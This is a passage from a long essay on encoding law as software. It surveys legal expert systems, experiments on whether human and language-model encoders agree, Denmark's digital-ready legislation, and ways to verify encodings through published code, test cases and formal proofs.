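An agency can save staff time if its program decides the plain cases and refers the rest. As with the park barrier, this requires a test for when to refer. Anne Gardner, a lawyer and computer scientist, worked on this problem at Stanford. In *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, Gardner (1983) set out to distinguish questions a program had enough information to resolve from those competent lawyers could argue either way. She published a book on the project in 1987.

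Gardner's program analysed exam questions about whether two parties had made a contract. Rissland, Ashley and Loui explain in *AI and Law* that Gardner was interested in what happens "when the rules run out", meaning that a rule uses a term which no further rule defines. At that point the program turned to examples, which were typical fact patterns rather than actual precedents. It tried to answer the easy questions and set out the possible lines of argument on the hard ones.

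A program of this kind for missed appointments might store "the claimant was in hospital" as an example of good cause, and "the claimant chose to do something else" as an example of its absence. Whether Ana had good cause would be an easy question if her flu put her in hospital. Whether Jonas did ought to be a hard one, but he did choose to do something else. If the program's description of his case leaves out the injured people, it will class him with Chloe and penalise him without referring the case to anyone.

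Bench-Capon and Visser doubt that anyone can reliably separate easy cases from hard ones. They add that much of legal reasoning consists of resolving the hard cases, which such a program does not attempt. This second objection matters less to an agency that only wants to clear its simple cases. An agency can also reduce the harm from sorting errors by letting the program excuse people but never penalise them. Using the records in the table, the program could safely excuse Ela and Grace. It could not excuse Farid without also excusing Hugo, so eight of the ten cases would go to an official.

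### Arguments from decided cases

Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed that a program should produce arguments instead of an answer. The encoder writes down reasons for and against applying the term, even where they conflict, and the program derives every argument that the facts support. For Jonas, it would report that he was preventing serious harm and that he never rang to explain. A person then chooses between the arguments. Bench-Capon and Sergot hoped that programs would eventually make this choice too, but the programs would need to represent what makes an argument persuasive.

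HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the same decade, took its arguments from precedents. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) applied it to American trade secret law, where one company accuses another of misusing confidential information. Precedents are difficult to use because legally similar cases may look nothing alike. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all three were dangerous but didn't look it.

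HYPO therefore compared cases along what its designers called dimensions. A dimension is a legally relevant scale with one party's best position at one end and the other party's best at the other. One of them was the number of outsiders to whom a company had disclosed its secret, since every disclosure weakens its claim. HYPO had 13 dimensions and a library of 33 cases. It ranked one precedent above another only if the first shared all the relevant dimensions that the second did, and at least one more. It then built an argument in three steps:

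1. One side cites the most similar precedent that favours it.
2. The other side points out differences and cites precedents of its own.
3. The first side distinguishes those precedents, or shows that its weak points did not prevent someone else from winning.

In a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, for example, HYPO cited *Space Aero* in support of the company claiming the secret. The defendant could reply that this company, unlike the one in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. HYPO stopped after the third step and left the user to judge who would win. Ashley could hardly have calculated the outcome statistically from 33 cases, since Bench-Capon estimates that this would have taken hundreds or thousands.

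The agency might find one tribunal decision that supports Jonas, excusing a woman who missed her appointment to give a neighbour first aid, and one that goes against him, penalising a man who missed his to help a friend move house. The official sees both, and Jonas can argue that a road accident is closer to the first. But the method depends on published decisions, and there may not be many, because few people are likely to appeal over one week's benefit.

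Precedents can also settle some cases. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes the philosopher John Horty's theory that each decision ranks the reasons involved, and that later courts must respect the ranking. If the first-aid decision ranked preventing serious harm above the duty to give notice, the agency has to excuse Jonas. If a claimant then misses an appointment for a religious festival, a reason that no tribunal has weighed, the existing ranking doesn't settle the case, and the new decision extends the ranking. On this theory, precedents leave less undecided as cases accumulate.

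Bench-Capon later proposed that how persuasive an argument is depends on what its audience values. In the American case *Pierson v. Post*, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it first. The majority found for Pierson because requiring the hunter to have seized the animal made the law clear. The dissenting judge preferred to encourage hunting, which he thought socially useful. Both arguments were good, and a program could choose between them only after someone had specified how to rank clarity against usefulness.

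### Classification by a language model

An agency can also give a language model the provision, its guidance and the claimant's account, and ask whether the claimant had good cause. This helps Jonas, because he can describe the accident in his own words and the model can consider a reason that nobody listed. It also helps Hugo if he writes only about the train and leaves out the rest of what happened.

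The developers who trained the model and the person at the agency who wrote its instructions both shape its answer. A sentence such as "claimants should normally have given notice" will probably count against Jonas, so whoever wrote it has done some of an encoder's work in ordinary English. An agency can run the same case many times and measure how often the answer changes, so Waddington's claim that AI necessarily produces inconsistent results that nobody can explain is too sweeping. But two claimants with the same reason may describe it differently and receive different decisions. The later discussion of agents that read the law directly covers how reliably models interpret it.

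Heydari and Leowald propose having a language model draft the legal analysis and a separate program check it. The checker can guarantee that a result about a deadline follows from the encoded rules, but for a term like "good cause" it can guarantee only that the analysis covers every required step and that each step follows from the last. It could reject a refusal that ignored the accident Jonas gave as his reason, but not one that considered the accident and gave it too little weight.

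### Rewriting the law, as Denmark does

The legislature can replace the phrase by enacting the short list as law. Chloe is then entitled to her excuse and Jonas is not, so all six mistakes in that column of the table disappear. Each person gets the same result as before, but the results no longer count as mistakes because the legal standard has changed. The advantage is that elected legislators make the choice in public instead of leaving it to an encoder.

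Nine Danish parties adopted this approach as general policy in January 2018. The government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* required new laws from July to be suitable for digital administration. Ministries should generally use objective criteria and unambiguous concepts. If public registers already hold data that support a law's concepts, drafters should reword the law so that authorities can use those data. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) requires a ministry that departs from the principles to give its reasons in the notes to the bill.

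The agency's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* describes a payment Denmark made to poorer families in 2023. Eligibility depended on objective criteria, including the number of children at home and whether a parent received one of several listed benefits. These criteria let the authorities pay most families automatically from register data. Families didn't have to persuade an official that they were struggling, and those with the same register entries were treated the same. But a family just as poor that received none of the listed benefits could not qualify by explaining its circumstances.

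The parties saw this drawback. Their agreement limits objective rules to matters that need no professional discretion, and they expected the time saved to go to harder cases, such as those about a child's welfare. They also suggested adding a residual category to the objective ones where marginalised citizens might otherwise lose out. For missed appointments, that would mean a list of accepted reasons followed by "or another equally serious reason", which an official would assess. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* accepts that the policy improves efficiency and equal treatment, but warns that it may oversimplify the law.

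Waddington shows how far such rewriting could go. Suppose a law requires anyone with a dog at home to display a notice that people can read from the street. To automate it fully, the legislature could instead require that software be able to read the notice in a street photograph of any address on the dog register. Someone could then break the law because a passer-by was blocking the camera. Waddington calls the idea ludicrous. He does defend flat rates in welfare law, because assessing each family's needs would take too long and different assessors would reach different results.

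The legislature could rewrite the law without making it harsher by letting everyone miss two appointments a year without giving a reason. A program could apply this rule perfectly. Jonas and Hugo would keep their benefits without having to prove anything, and Ela would risk losing hers only if her son went into hospital a third time.

### A human standard for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles, rather than listing everything a safe vehicle must do. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Engineers and regulators then have to work out what this means in tests and accident statistics.

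The standard suits driving partly because a regulator can compare results over millions of miles. An agency could likewise require its software to make no more mistakes than a careful and competent official. The longer list in the table would fail that test, because it makes four mistakes and the official makes two. But Jonas has only one appointment and one penalty, and benefit law entitles him to a correct decision in his own case, however well the system treats everyone else.

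### When a fixed rule is unlawful

If the statute still contains the words "good cause" but the agency's program applies only the list, Jonas can argue that the agency checked whether his reason was on its list when the statute required it to decide whether the reason was good. He can also rely on the word "may", which gives the agency discretion not to penalise someone even when there was no good cause. In English administrative law, an authority must not "fetter" its discretion by binding itself to a fixed policy and refusing to consider exceptions. A program that automatically withholds benefit from everyone whose reason is not on the list fetters the agency's discretion in this way.

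The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Notat om forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges it-løsninger* (2015), a memo on the administrative law that applies to public IT systems, tells officials to check whether a provision requires discretion or allows exceptions. As a general rule, it permits fully automated decisions only where purely objective criteria settle them.

The usual reply is that consistency is also a legal value. Two people who miss an appointment for the same reason should get the same result whichever official they speak to, and a published list lets claimants know in advance what will count. English courts accept much of this. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and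 accepted that an authority with many applications may develop a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

An agency can lawfully start from a list if Jonas, who has something new to say, can put his reason to an official with the power to depart from it. An unread comment box would not be enough, nor would an official whose managers expect the program's answer every time.

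## Testing whether encoders agree

Two encoders would probably write different lists of good reasons for missing an appointment. A speed limit or a section of a copyright statute looks easier to encode. If encoding such provisions were mechanical, competent people working separately would produce programs with the same results, apart from a few mistakes. Only a handful of experiments have tested this, first with people and more recently with language models, and they measure agreement in quite different ways.

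### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Alice Witt and colleagues gave three experienced coders the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act to encode in defeasible deontic logic. Horner and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, report its results. The coders first worked alone. They then agreed on a common set of terms (names for the basic facts the rules refer to) and wrote the rules separately again. In each phase the researchers measured how many terms and rules matched exactly and how many matched in meaning.

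| | Exact match | Match in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, coders working alone | 0–10% | about 50% |
| Rules, coders working alone | 0% | about 3% |
| Terms, after agreeing on a common set | 30–56% | 85% |
| Rules, after agreeing on a common set | 10–30% | 26–53% |

Working alone, the coders wrote no identical rules, and hardly any of their rules had the same meaning. Once they had agreed on terms, between a quarter and a half of the rules matched in meaning. This is the most direct evidence available that shared definitions reduce the differences between coders' rules. But the coders had already encoded the provisions once, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

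The 3% probably exaggerates how differently the coders understood the Act. A rule contains several terms, and two rules differ if any one of their terms differs. Suppose every rule has five terms and two coders match on each term half the time. Their rules then match 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. If they match on 85% of terms, the figure rises to 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%. Both numbers are close to what the study found. Five terms per rule is a guess, but the calculation suggests that differences in vocabulary could explain most of the disagreement about rules.

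Some differences in vocabulary don't change a program's results. Burdon and colleagues give an example from the Australian statute on financial products, where section 994P concerns conduct that caused, or is likely to cause, people to suffer loss or damage. One coder might treat this as a single fact. Another might split it into four: caused loss, caused damage, likely to cause loss and likely to cause damage. The two texts would have no terms in common, yet both programs would classify any conduct in the same way. Conversely, two programs that differ only in whether they use `<` or `<=` for a filing deadline look almost identical but treat people who file on the last day differently.

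The Copyright Act study therefore shows that experienced coders write very different code, but not how often those differences would change a decision. To find that out, researchers have to run the programs on the same facts.

### A speed limit in 52 versions

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues ran such a test in 2013. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how they gave computer science students at the US Military Academy the speed limits and speed data from a commuter's Toyota Prius. The students had two weeks to write programs to issue mock tickets. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

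The 52 programmers each worked alone, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives figures for two of the groups. For the same 66-minute drive, the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets, or about one every eight seconds, although the driver had rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles an hour. The intent group issued one ticket. These figures are presumably averages, since each student wrote a separate program.

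For example, suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour. The car does 57 for 40 seconds, slows to 54 for five seconds and then does 57 for another 20. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues 60 tickets, and one that tickets each unbroken stretch of speeding issues two. A program that ignores dips of less than ten seconds issues one ticket, and one that allows a margin of 5 miles an hour issues none. The speed limit alone doesn't determine which program is right. Police officers seldom had to decide this, because they measure a car's speed once or twice and usually overlook the first few miles an hour over the limit. A margin also has a practical justification, because on hilly roads the test car went over the limit even with its cruise control set to it.

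These results are good evidence that encoding even a simple numerical rule involves interpretation, because the programs gave different results from identical data and each difference arose from a recognisable question. But the two groups had different instructions, so the gap between 498 and one does not show disagreement. The range from no tickets to one per reading covers all 52 programmers, so it does not show how much those with the same instructions differed. The students also had no legal training. A traffic lawyer might have been able to tell them what counts as one offence. If so, part of the spread reflects the students' ignorance of the law rather than gaps in it.

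The researchers concluded that results can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions, such as drafting a software specification and testing the program rigorously. This fits the second phase of the Copyright Act study. But someone must still choose between 60 tickets and none, and whoever writes the specification makes that choice for all the programmers. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want their own systems to monitor their driving, they overwhelmingly said no.

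### Agreeing on which words are open

In a 2024 experiment with 26 participants, mostly law students at Maastricht University, people also disagreed about which words were open-textured. An agency therefore may not avoid such surprises by listing the doubtful words before anyone writes code. The researchers used "open-textured" more broadly than Waismann did, for any word whose vagueness, ambiguity or contested meaning would hinder encoding. In the main part of the experiment, 20 students worked in pairs. Each read about 5,000 words of European law, including parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Convention on Human Rights, and flagged the open-textured words.

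The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because nobody would flag most words in a statute. If two students each flag 10% of the words at random, they will treat 82% of the words alike, and their kappa is 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If they treat 95% alike, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72.

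When the students worked alone, the average kappa between partners was only 0.24. After each student had reviewed the partner's list and accepted or rejected its words, the average rose to 0.70. Some of this increase surely reflects real agreement, since it is easy to overlook a word in a long text and recognise the problem once somebody points it out. But it is also easier to accept a word on a partner's list than to argue about it. The researchers checked for this by comparing the reasons students gave in the two rounds. The mix of reasons stayed much the same, but this does little to rule out that students accepted words out of politeness.

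The students also rated how open each word was, from 1 to 5. When two students independently flagged the same word, their ratings differed by 1.1 points on average. The researchers considered this difference small, but ratings picked at random would differ by only 1.6 points on average.

The disagreement affects how much of a law seems suitable for encoding. In the GDPR, 48% of clauses contain an open-textured word if one counts only the words on which partners had independently agreed, and about 75% do if one counts every word that anybody flagged. Neither figure is a good estimate for statutes in general, because the researchers chose laws in which they expected to find many such words. Nobody in the experiment encoded anything or decided a case, so the experiment shows only that people differ about where interpretation is needed.

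### How one team reached agreement

The Queensland team that encoded the statute on financial products also began by listing doubtful passages. Burdon and colleagues describe four steps. First, three legally trained research assistants encoded what they could from a literal reading and recorded every provision that did not yield a definite answer. They and the project's academics then searched for material that might help, such as the regulator's guide. Next, the software company Realta Logic chose a reading, based largely on what businesses need for automated compliance. Finally, the assistants encoded that reading.

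The team produced one shared version, so its work did not test whether independent encoders agree. It does show that a team can reach agreement by having someone decide which interpretation to use. Realta had no authority to interpret the statute, the courts had not yet ruled on it, and the regulator's guide has no legal effect. A team instructed by a consumer group might have chosen differently in some places and been just as consistent.

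The team also had to choose between ways of writing the same duty. Section 994F(3) requires firms to keep certain information about how they distribute a product. In simplified form, the team considered these two versions:

```
Version 1
  a & b & c => information
  information & circumstances => [O] record_information

Version 2
  a & circumstances => [O] record_a
  b & circumstances => [O] record_b
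  c & circumstances => [O] record_c
```

The team adopted version 2, because in version 1 only the names connect the information with the duty to record it. The versions can also produce different results, for example when a firm has items a and b but not c. Version 1 then gives the firm no duty to record anything, because it never establishes that there is any `information`, while version 2 requires the firm to record a and b. Choosing between the versions looks like a matter of coding style, and a coder could easily do it without telling a lawyer.

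### Language models as encoders

Encoding by hand is slow, so several teams have tested whether language models can do it. The models tested are all at least a year old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. How the researchers defined a correct encoding will stay relevant longer than the models' scores.

Horner and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 22 short passages from the Australian code on telephone complaints. The researchers judged each encoded rule themselves using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had confused a permission with an obligation, and compared the better results with an encoding by experts. The expert version had 52 rules for these passages, and the best attempts reproduced 36 of them (69%) with the same conditions and conclusion. The models labelled obligations, permissions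 and prohibitions correctly every time.

The models had the same trouble with vocabulary as the three human coders. Where the experts used the term `resolvable15Days` throughout, the models used `resolveIn15Days` in one passage and `resolvedBy15Days` in another, which a program treats as unrelated facts. When the researchers supplied a list of the terms already in use, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places. Agreed terms did help the people in the Copyright Act study, who presumably knew what each one meant.

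*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into structured rules. It was tested with GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini on documents that included part of the EU's AI Act and the American rules on medical privacy. Its output counted as correct if it matched rules extracted by two annotators, who worked independently and had a senior reviewer settle their differences. The annotators agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (a kappa of 0.83) and less well on what harm the rule was meant to prevent (0.64).

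The models showed the same pattern more strongly. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini found 94% of the passages with rules, but the content of its rules, such as their conditions and requirements, had an average similarity of only 0.39 out of 1 to the human versions. The paper describes the rules as closely matching strong human baselines, which is fair for finding rules but not for stating them. Another language model judged most of the similarity, so the score is uncertain. Common errors included dropping qualifiers and blurring the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". The human set also contains 427 rules, the same number the system produced after removing duplicates, which raises some doubt about whether the annotators worked independently of its output.

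Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, judged their encodings by results. GPT-5 translated privacy and AI laws into code with a checklist of factual questions, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions for each case. The hardest test used 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator, and an answer was correct if it identified a violation of the same article as the regulator had. The system found 80% of the violations. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of that percentage and the share of reported violations that were correct, was 55.3%, which implies that only about 42% of the violations it reported were correct. That share was about 18% when the small model worked without the code.

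Testing against a regulator's decisions is clearly better than testing against a colleague's encoding, but it tests the whole system and not the translation alone. When Kim and colleagues removed the step that adapts the checklist to the facts of a case, the share of Korean violations the system found fell by 38 percentage points. Much of its performance therefore depends on how it interprets facts. The system also checks and revises its own code. Ten rounds worked best, and with 14 the score on the Korean cases fell by 16 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the checking ensures that the code is a well-formed procedure, not that it preserves the meaning of the law.

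The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments on food assistance and public health insurance rules in seven US states, with ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o. The team asked the models questions about eligibility, had them write rules in a template and had them generate code. It ran the template experiment with and without the policy documents. The comparison is useful because a model without the document has to rely on its training data, which may include another state's rules or last year's income limits.

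### The missing gold standard

Researchers call the set of correct answers in such a test the gold standard. For most software, the specification supplies these answers. The programmer of a legal program has to make sure it captures what Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, calls "the letter and intent of the law", but the meaning of the law is what is in doubt. Horner and colleagues argue that a true gold standard would have to be the authentic interpretation of the provision. In some countries, only courts can give that interpretation, and only for provisions disputed before them.

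The gold standard is usually another encoding, with its own faults. One clause of the telephone code applies if customers either are unhappy with how long their complaint will take or ask the company to treat it as urgent. The expert encoding left out the second condition. Some of the models included it, and the scoring method counted their extra rules as errors. Researchers also disagree on the size of the gold standard. An earlier team counted 36 rules in the same sections where Horner and colleagues found 52.

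Without a gold standard, agreement between encoders is hard to interpret. Ten programmers who use Java's date library will all round dates down, so they will agree even though none of them has interpreted the law. Lawyers from the same university may share a habit of reading "income" as income before tax. Language models may well agree for a similar reason, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Having a second model check the first is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

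Disagreement can also mislead, because it may come from carelessness, such as leaving out half of a condition, rather than from different readings of the statute. One way to tell is to show both encoders a case on which their programs disagree and ask each to justify the result. If one of them withdraws, the difference was probably a slip. If both can defend their answers from the law, the provision is open on that point, and someone with authority should settle it. The differences between the speed-limit programs would survive this test, since a lawyer could argue for one ticket per stretch or for a margin of error. Nobody knows how many of the differences in the Copyright Act study would survive it.

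An agency running such a comparison should count the people affected rather than the lines of code that differ. A disagreement about how to round dates and a disagreement about whether to measure income before or after tax might each change only one line, but the one about income would affect far more claimants.

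## Checking an encoding by publication, testing and proof

An agency can compare two encodings because it employs the people who write them, but a claimant usually sees only the result. Someone outside the agency, such as the claimant's lawyer or a researcher, can check the program by reading its code, comparing its results with those from another source, or asking for a proof that it meets its specification. Each method misses mistakes that another would catch.

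### Reading the code

In 2021 Merigoux and colleagues on the Catala team encoded French family benefits, governed by 27 articles of the social security code. They ran test cases through their program and the government's public simulator and found no differences. But the simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so they read its source code, which was available as part of OpenFisca, the open model of French taxes and benefits. The relevant file had only 365 lines of Python, and in reading it they noticed a missing rule that the test cases had not revealed. The income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca made no exception for them. The project corrected the error after the team reported it.

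France has also released the program that calculates its income tax, which the tax administration wrote in its own language, M. The code is available under a free licence in *calculette-impots-m-source-code* (2017), a repository of Etalab, the government's open-data office. Researchers reverse-engineered the rules of M. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* gave the language a precise mathematical definition and used an automatic solver to find general properties of the tax, which could help economists study how it redistributes income. In 2021, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* described Mlang, an open-source tool that converts M into modern languages such as Python and removes the need for handwritten workarounds in C. By then, the administration was officially moving its own system to Mlang.

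Outsiders could therefore study the tax program and even improve it, but they could not easily tell whether it followed the law. Merigoux and colleagues took one expression from the published files and asked which article of law it was meant to encode. They thought nobody could tell without knowing what the programmer was thinking.

OpenTaxSolver is a free program for preparing American tax returns, developed outside the tax authority. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, count 27 form programs and about 16,000 lines of code in its 2025 edition, up from 24 programs and about 14,000 lines a year earlier.

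To reproduce a decision, a reader needs both the source code and the parameters, meaning the rates, limits and amounts that change from year to year. *Income tax*, a file from the French research institute IPP, lists the parameters for the French income tax and cites the laws and decrees behind them wherever possible. Out-of-date parameters can cause many errors. In Bae's test on 2,000 invented American returns, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. Readers therefore need a version history that matches each decision to the code in force at the time. Etalab's copy of the French tax code received no updates for years after September 2020, and by 2022 researchers were citing another site.

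People checking the published code also need to know how the agency collects its data, because reading the code won't reveal a badly worded question on a form. They also need evidence that the agency runs the same program it published. An auditor could compare the two, or the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the running program. If neither happens, people can still collect real decision letters and check whether the published code produces the same amounts.

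### Rebuilding France's housing benefits

French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, set out to compare the program that calculates them with the law. The national family benefits agency had published only the older part of its system, from about 1997, and the team found it unreadable. The agency's programmers had written the newer, unpublished part in a commercial product's proprietary language.

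The team therefore wrote its own version in Catala. A lawyer and a programmer worked through 106 pages of statutes and regulations and produced about 7,000 lines of code. This took up to two months of one person's working time, including 50 hours of pair programming. *Experience report* (Merigoux 2023) points out that few such experiments had tried to replicate a program already in use by an administration.

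The work exposed mistakes in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing. The government corrected both in July 2022 after the team reported them. The team also found that the agency's forms reflected choices made by programmers. One form asks for medical information, a child's date of conception, probably because this makes the calculation easier. *Rules, Computation and Politics* sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and making parts of the rule invisible. Because the team could not use the agency's code, it could not establish whether the agency was paying people the right amounts.

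### Test cases and second encodings

Test cases check a program without anyone reading it. Each pairs the facts of a case with the expected result. Lawyers at the French tax administration write such cases, and Bae reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable ones for 2018. The administration keeps them private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. It also supplied the expected results, so passing shows that Mlang's results match the administration's, which may rest on a misread provision. Programmers and lawyers at one French administration told Merigoux and colleagues that budget restrictions reduced the number and quality of the tests.

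Software can generate many more test cases. *CUTECat* runs a Catala program on one set of facts, records the conditions it meets, and then works out new facts that would change the outcome of one of them. On French and American laws, it produced hundreds of thousands of different cases in less than seven hours of computing time. This is a good way to find someone like the student carer, whose case stops the program with a conflict. But if a program returns a wrong amount that looks ordinary, someone who knows the law still has to notice, and nobody can check hundreds of thousands of amounts by hand.

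A second encoding can supply the expected results. Developers have compared PolicyEngine, an open model of American taxes, with TAXSIM, a research calculator, for the years 2021–2025. Bae mentions a project by Vernie and Grabmair in which a solver searches for facts on which AI-written encodings of EU provisions give different results. Testers then don't have to guess which cases to try, but the search misses any misreading that the encodings share.

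Occasionally, a real event settles which reading of a law to encode. Competing readings of Italy's electoral law produce different lists of elected deputies when applied to the 2022 votes, and one of those lists matches the official outcome.

### What Korean companies said about themselves

Bae's November 2026 study uses real outcomes on a much larger scale. It compares the results of Bae's program for small and medium enterprise status in South Korea with the status that 1,677 listed companies reported in their annual reports for 2015–2023. The status brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. The companies didn't know Bae's reading of the law, so their statements could contradict it.

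The program agreed with 89.1% of the 10,901 statements. Among companies within 20% of the revenue limit, where the details of the rule matter most, it agreed with 76.8%. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements. About 32% pointed to the program's omission of a requirement that excludes companies belonging to large groups. Another 27% pointed to a grace period that the company had used before the data began. Most of the disagreements therefore seem to come from missing information rather than from misreading the law.

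The study also tested Bae's reading of the transitional provision that protected companies above the new limits until 31 March 2018. Growing companies normally get three years' grace, but the provision says that companies it protects do not count as small or medium enterprises under the grace rule. This might mean only that they cannot use both protections at once. A company still above the limits in April 2018 would then begin its grace period and keep its status in its reports for 2018 to 2020. Or it might mean that these companies never get grace, in which case the company would lose its status in its 2018 report.

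The reading without grace fits 130 of the 189 statements on which the two readings differ. Those statements come from 78 companies, of which 51 mostly fit the reading without grace, 26 mostly fit the reading with grace and one is tied. The wording of the reports also supports the reading without grace. All six companies that said when their status had ended gave dates that fit it. Nearly all the companies that fit the reading with grace repeated, word for word, the sentence they had used while the transitional provision still protected them, which suggests habit more than a considered view. Bae also argues that a company that says it has outgrown the status has probably thought about the rule, because it loses benefits by saying so.

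Companies have no authority to decide what the law means, so Bae also considered ordinary legal arguments. The provision excludes certain companies from the grace rule and sets no end date for the exclusion. One stated reason for the amendment was to limit how often a company can outgrow the criteria and keep the status. A practising lawyer preferred the same reading but recommended presenting both readings.

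The records were also fragile evidence. About 2% of the labels that Bae's software first extracted from the reports were wrong, and the split between the readings was close until Bae corrected them. Bae had also used the records to choose the year in which the ordinary grace period starts. To check that choice, Bae randomly divided the companies into halves 1,000 times and chose the year using only one half each time. The year was always the same, but this check would not reveal a mistake that most companies share.

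Bae then had four language models write their own versions of the rules. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash a fuller selection of provisions instead of a fixed list raised its agreement with Bae's program by 2.1 percentage points, but its agreement with the companies' statements by only 0.6 points. Grading an encoding against the grader's own reading can therefore exaggerate an improvement. Bae also had to discard a first round of results because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of its 78 logs. Testers need to keep the expected answers away from the encoder, whether a person or a model.

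A comparison with German hospitals suggests where encoding should stop. When a hospital falls below the minimum number of certain procedures, insurers decide whether it may continue to perform them, based on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of data, the share of such hospital sites allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%, and no numerical threshold could have reproduced those decisions.

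### Proving two lines of code

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Take the earlier benefit that falls by 30 cents for every dollar of weekly income above $200, and suppose that the full amount is $90 a week. The program needs two lines, in which `max` picks the larger of two numbers:

```
excess  = max(0, income - 200)
benefit = max(0, 90 - 0.30 * excess)
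```

The specification lists the correct result for every income:

- Up to $200, the benefit is $90.
- Between $200 and $500, it is 90 − 0.30 × (income − 200).
- From $500 upwards, it is zero.

The proof has one case for each income range. If income is at most 200, then `income - 200` is zero or negative, so `excess` is 0 and the benefit is 90. If income is between 200 and 500, `excess` is income − 200, which is less than 300, so the reduction is less than 90 and the program returns the amount in the specification. If income is 500 or more, the reduction is at least 90, so the second `max` returns 0. The three ranges cover every possible income, so the program always meets its specification, assuming exact arithmetic.

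Now suppose the statute excludes child support from income, but whoever wrote the specification overlooked this and counted all money received. A parent who earns $260 and receives $50 in child support should get $72. The program uses an income of $310 and pays $57. The proof remains valid because it treats `income` as a number and does not depend on where the number came from.

The table compares this mistake with two others.

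| Mistake | Reading the published code | Comparing it with a second encoding | Comparing it with decision letters | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer types 0.03 instead of 0.30 | Found, if the reader is careful | Found | Missed, because the letters contain the same error | Found |
| The specification counts child support as income | Found only if the reader checks what `income` includes | Found only if the other encoder read the statute differently | Missed, because the letters contain the same error | Missed |
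| The agency publishes corrected code but still runs the old version | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |

The specification in this example is longer than the program. It is a second encoding, in mathematical notation, and the proof shows that the two give the same result for every income. A more useful specification may be a short requirement that an official can approve without reading formulas, such as "nobody should end up with less money by earning more". The program meets this requirement because each extra dollar earned reduces the benefit by at most 30 cents. A solver can often check such requirements automatically by searching for a counterexample and proving that none exists.

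Short requirements also leave a lot unchecked. For German legal deadlines, Heydari and Leowald propose proving that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, but a program that set every deadline a year late would meet that requirement.

Chataing, one of Catala's designers, recognised this limit when planning the language. If lawyers and programmers annotate the law correctly, software can derive a conforming program from the annotations, but someone must then check the annotations. COHUBICOL quotes the project's later claim to provide "a high level of assurance regarding the code-law faithfulness". The proof that Merigoux and colleagues completed in 2021 is narrower, showing that one delicate step in Catala's translation software preserves the meaning of general rules and exceptions. It took 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work, during which the team discovered that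 the theorem it had first hoped to prove was false. The finished proof is good evidence that the software handles exceptions as its designers intended, but whether the code matches the statute still depends on the lawyer and programmer who read the statute together.

Catala was still under active development in 2026. CatalaLang's *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law* announces a preview of version 1.0 after more than a year without a release, and CatalaLang was still updating the code in May. Most applications have been in tax law, but in October *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applied the language to a rule of Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors challenge transactions made before a bankruptcy. People write the Catala rules by hand, and a language model supplies the inputs that call for judgement.

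### Cheaper proofs and the remaining gap

AI is making formal proofs easier to produce. Heydari and Leowald cite systems that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025 with computer-checked proofs, and AI has since proved research-level theorems in the same way. A proof like the one for Catala's translation software would probably take much less human work today.

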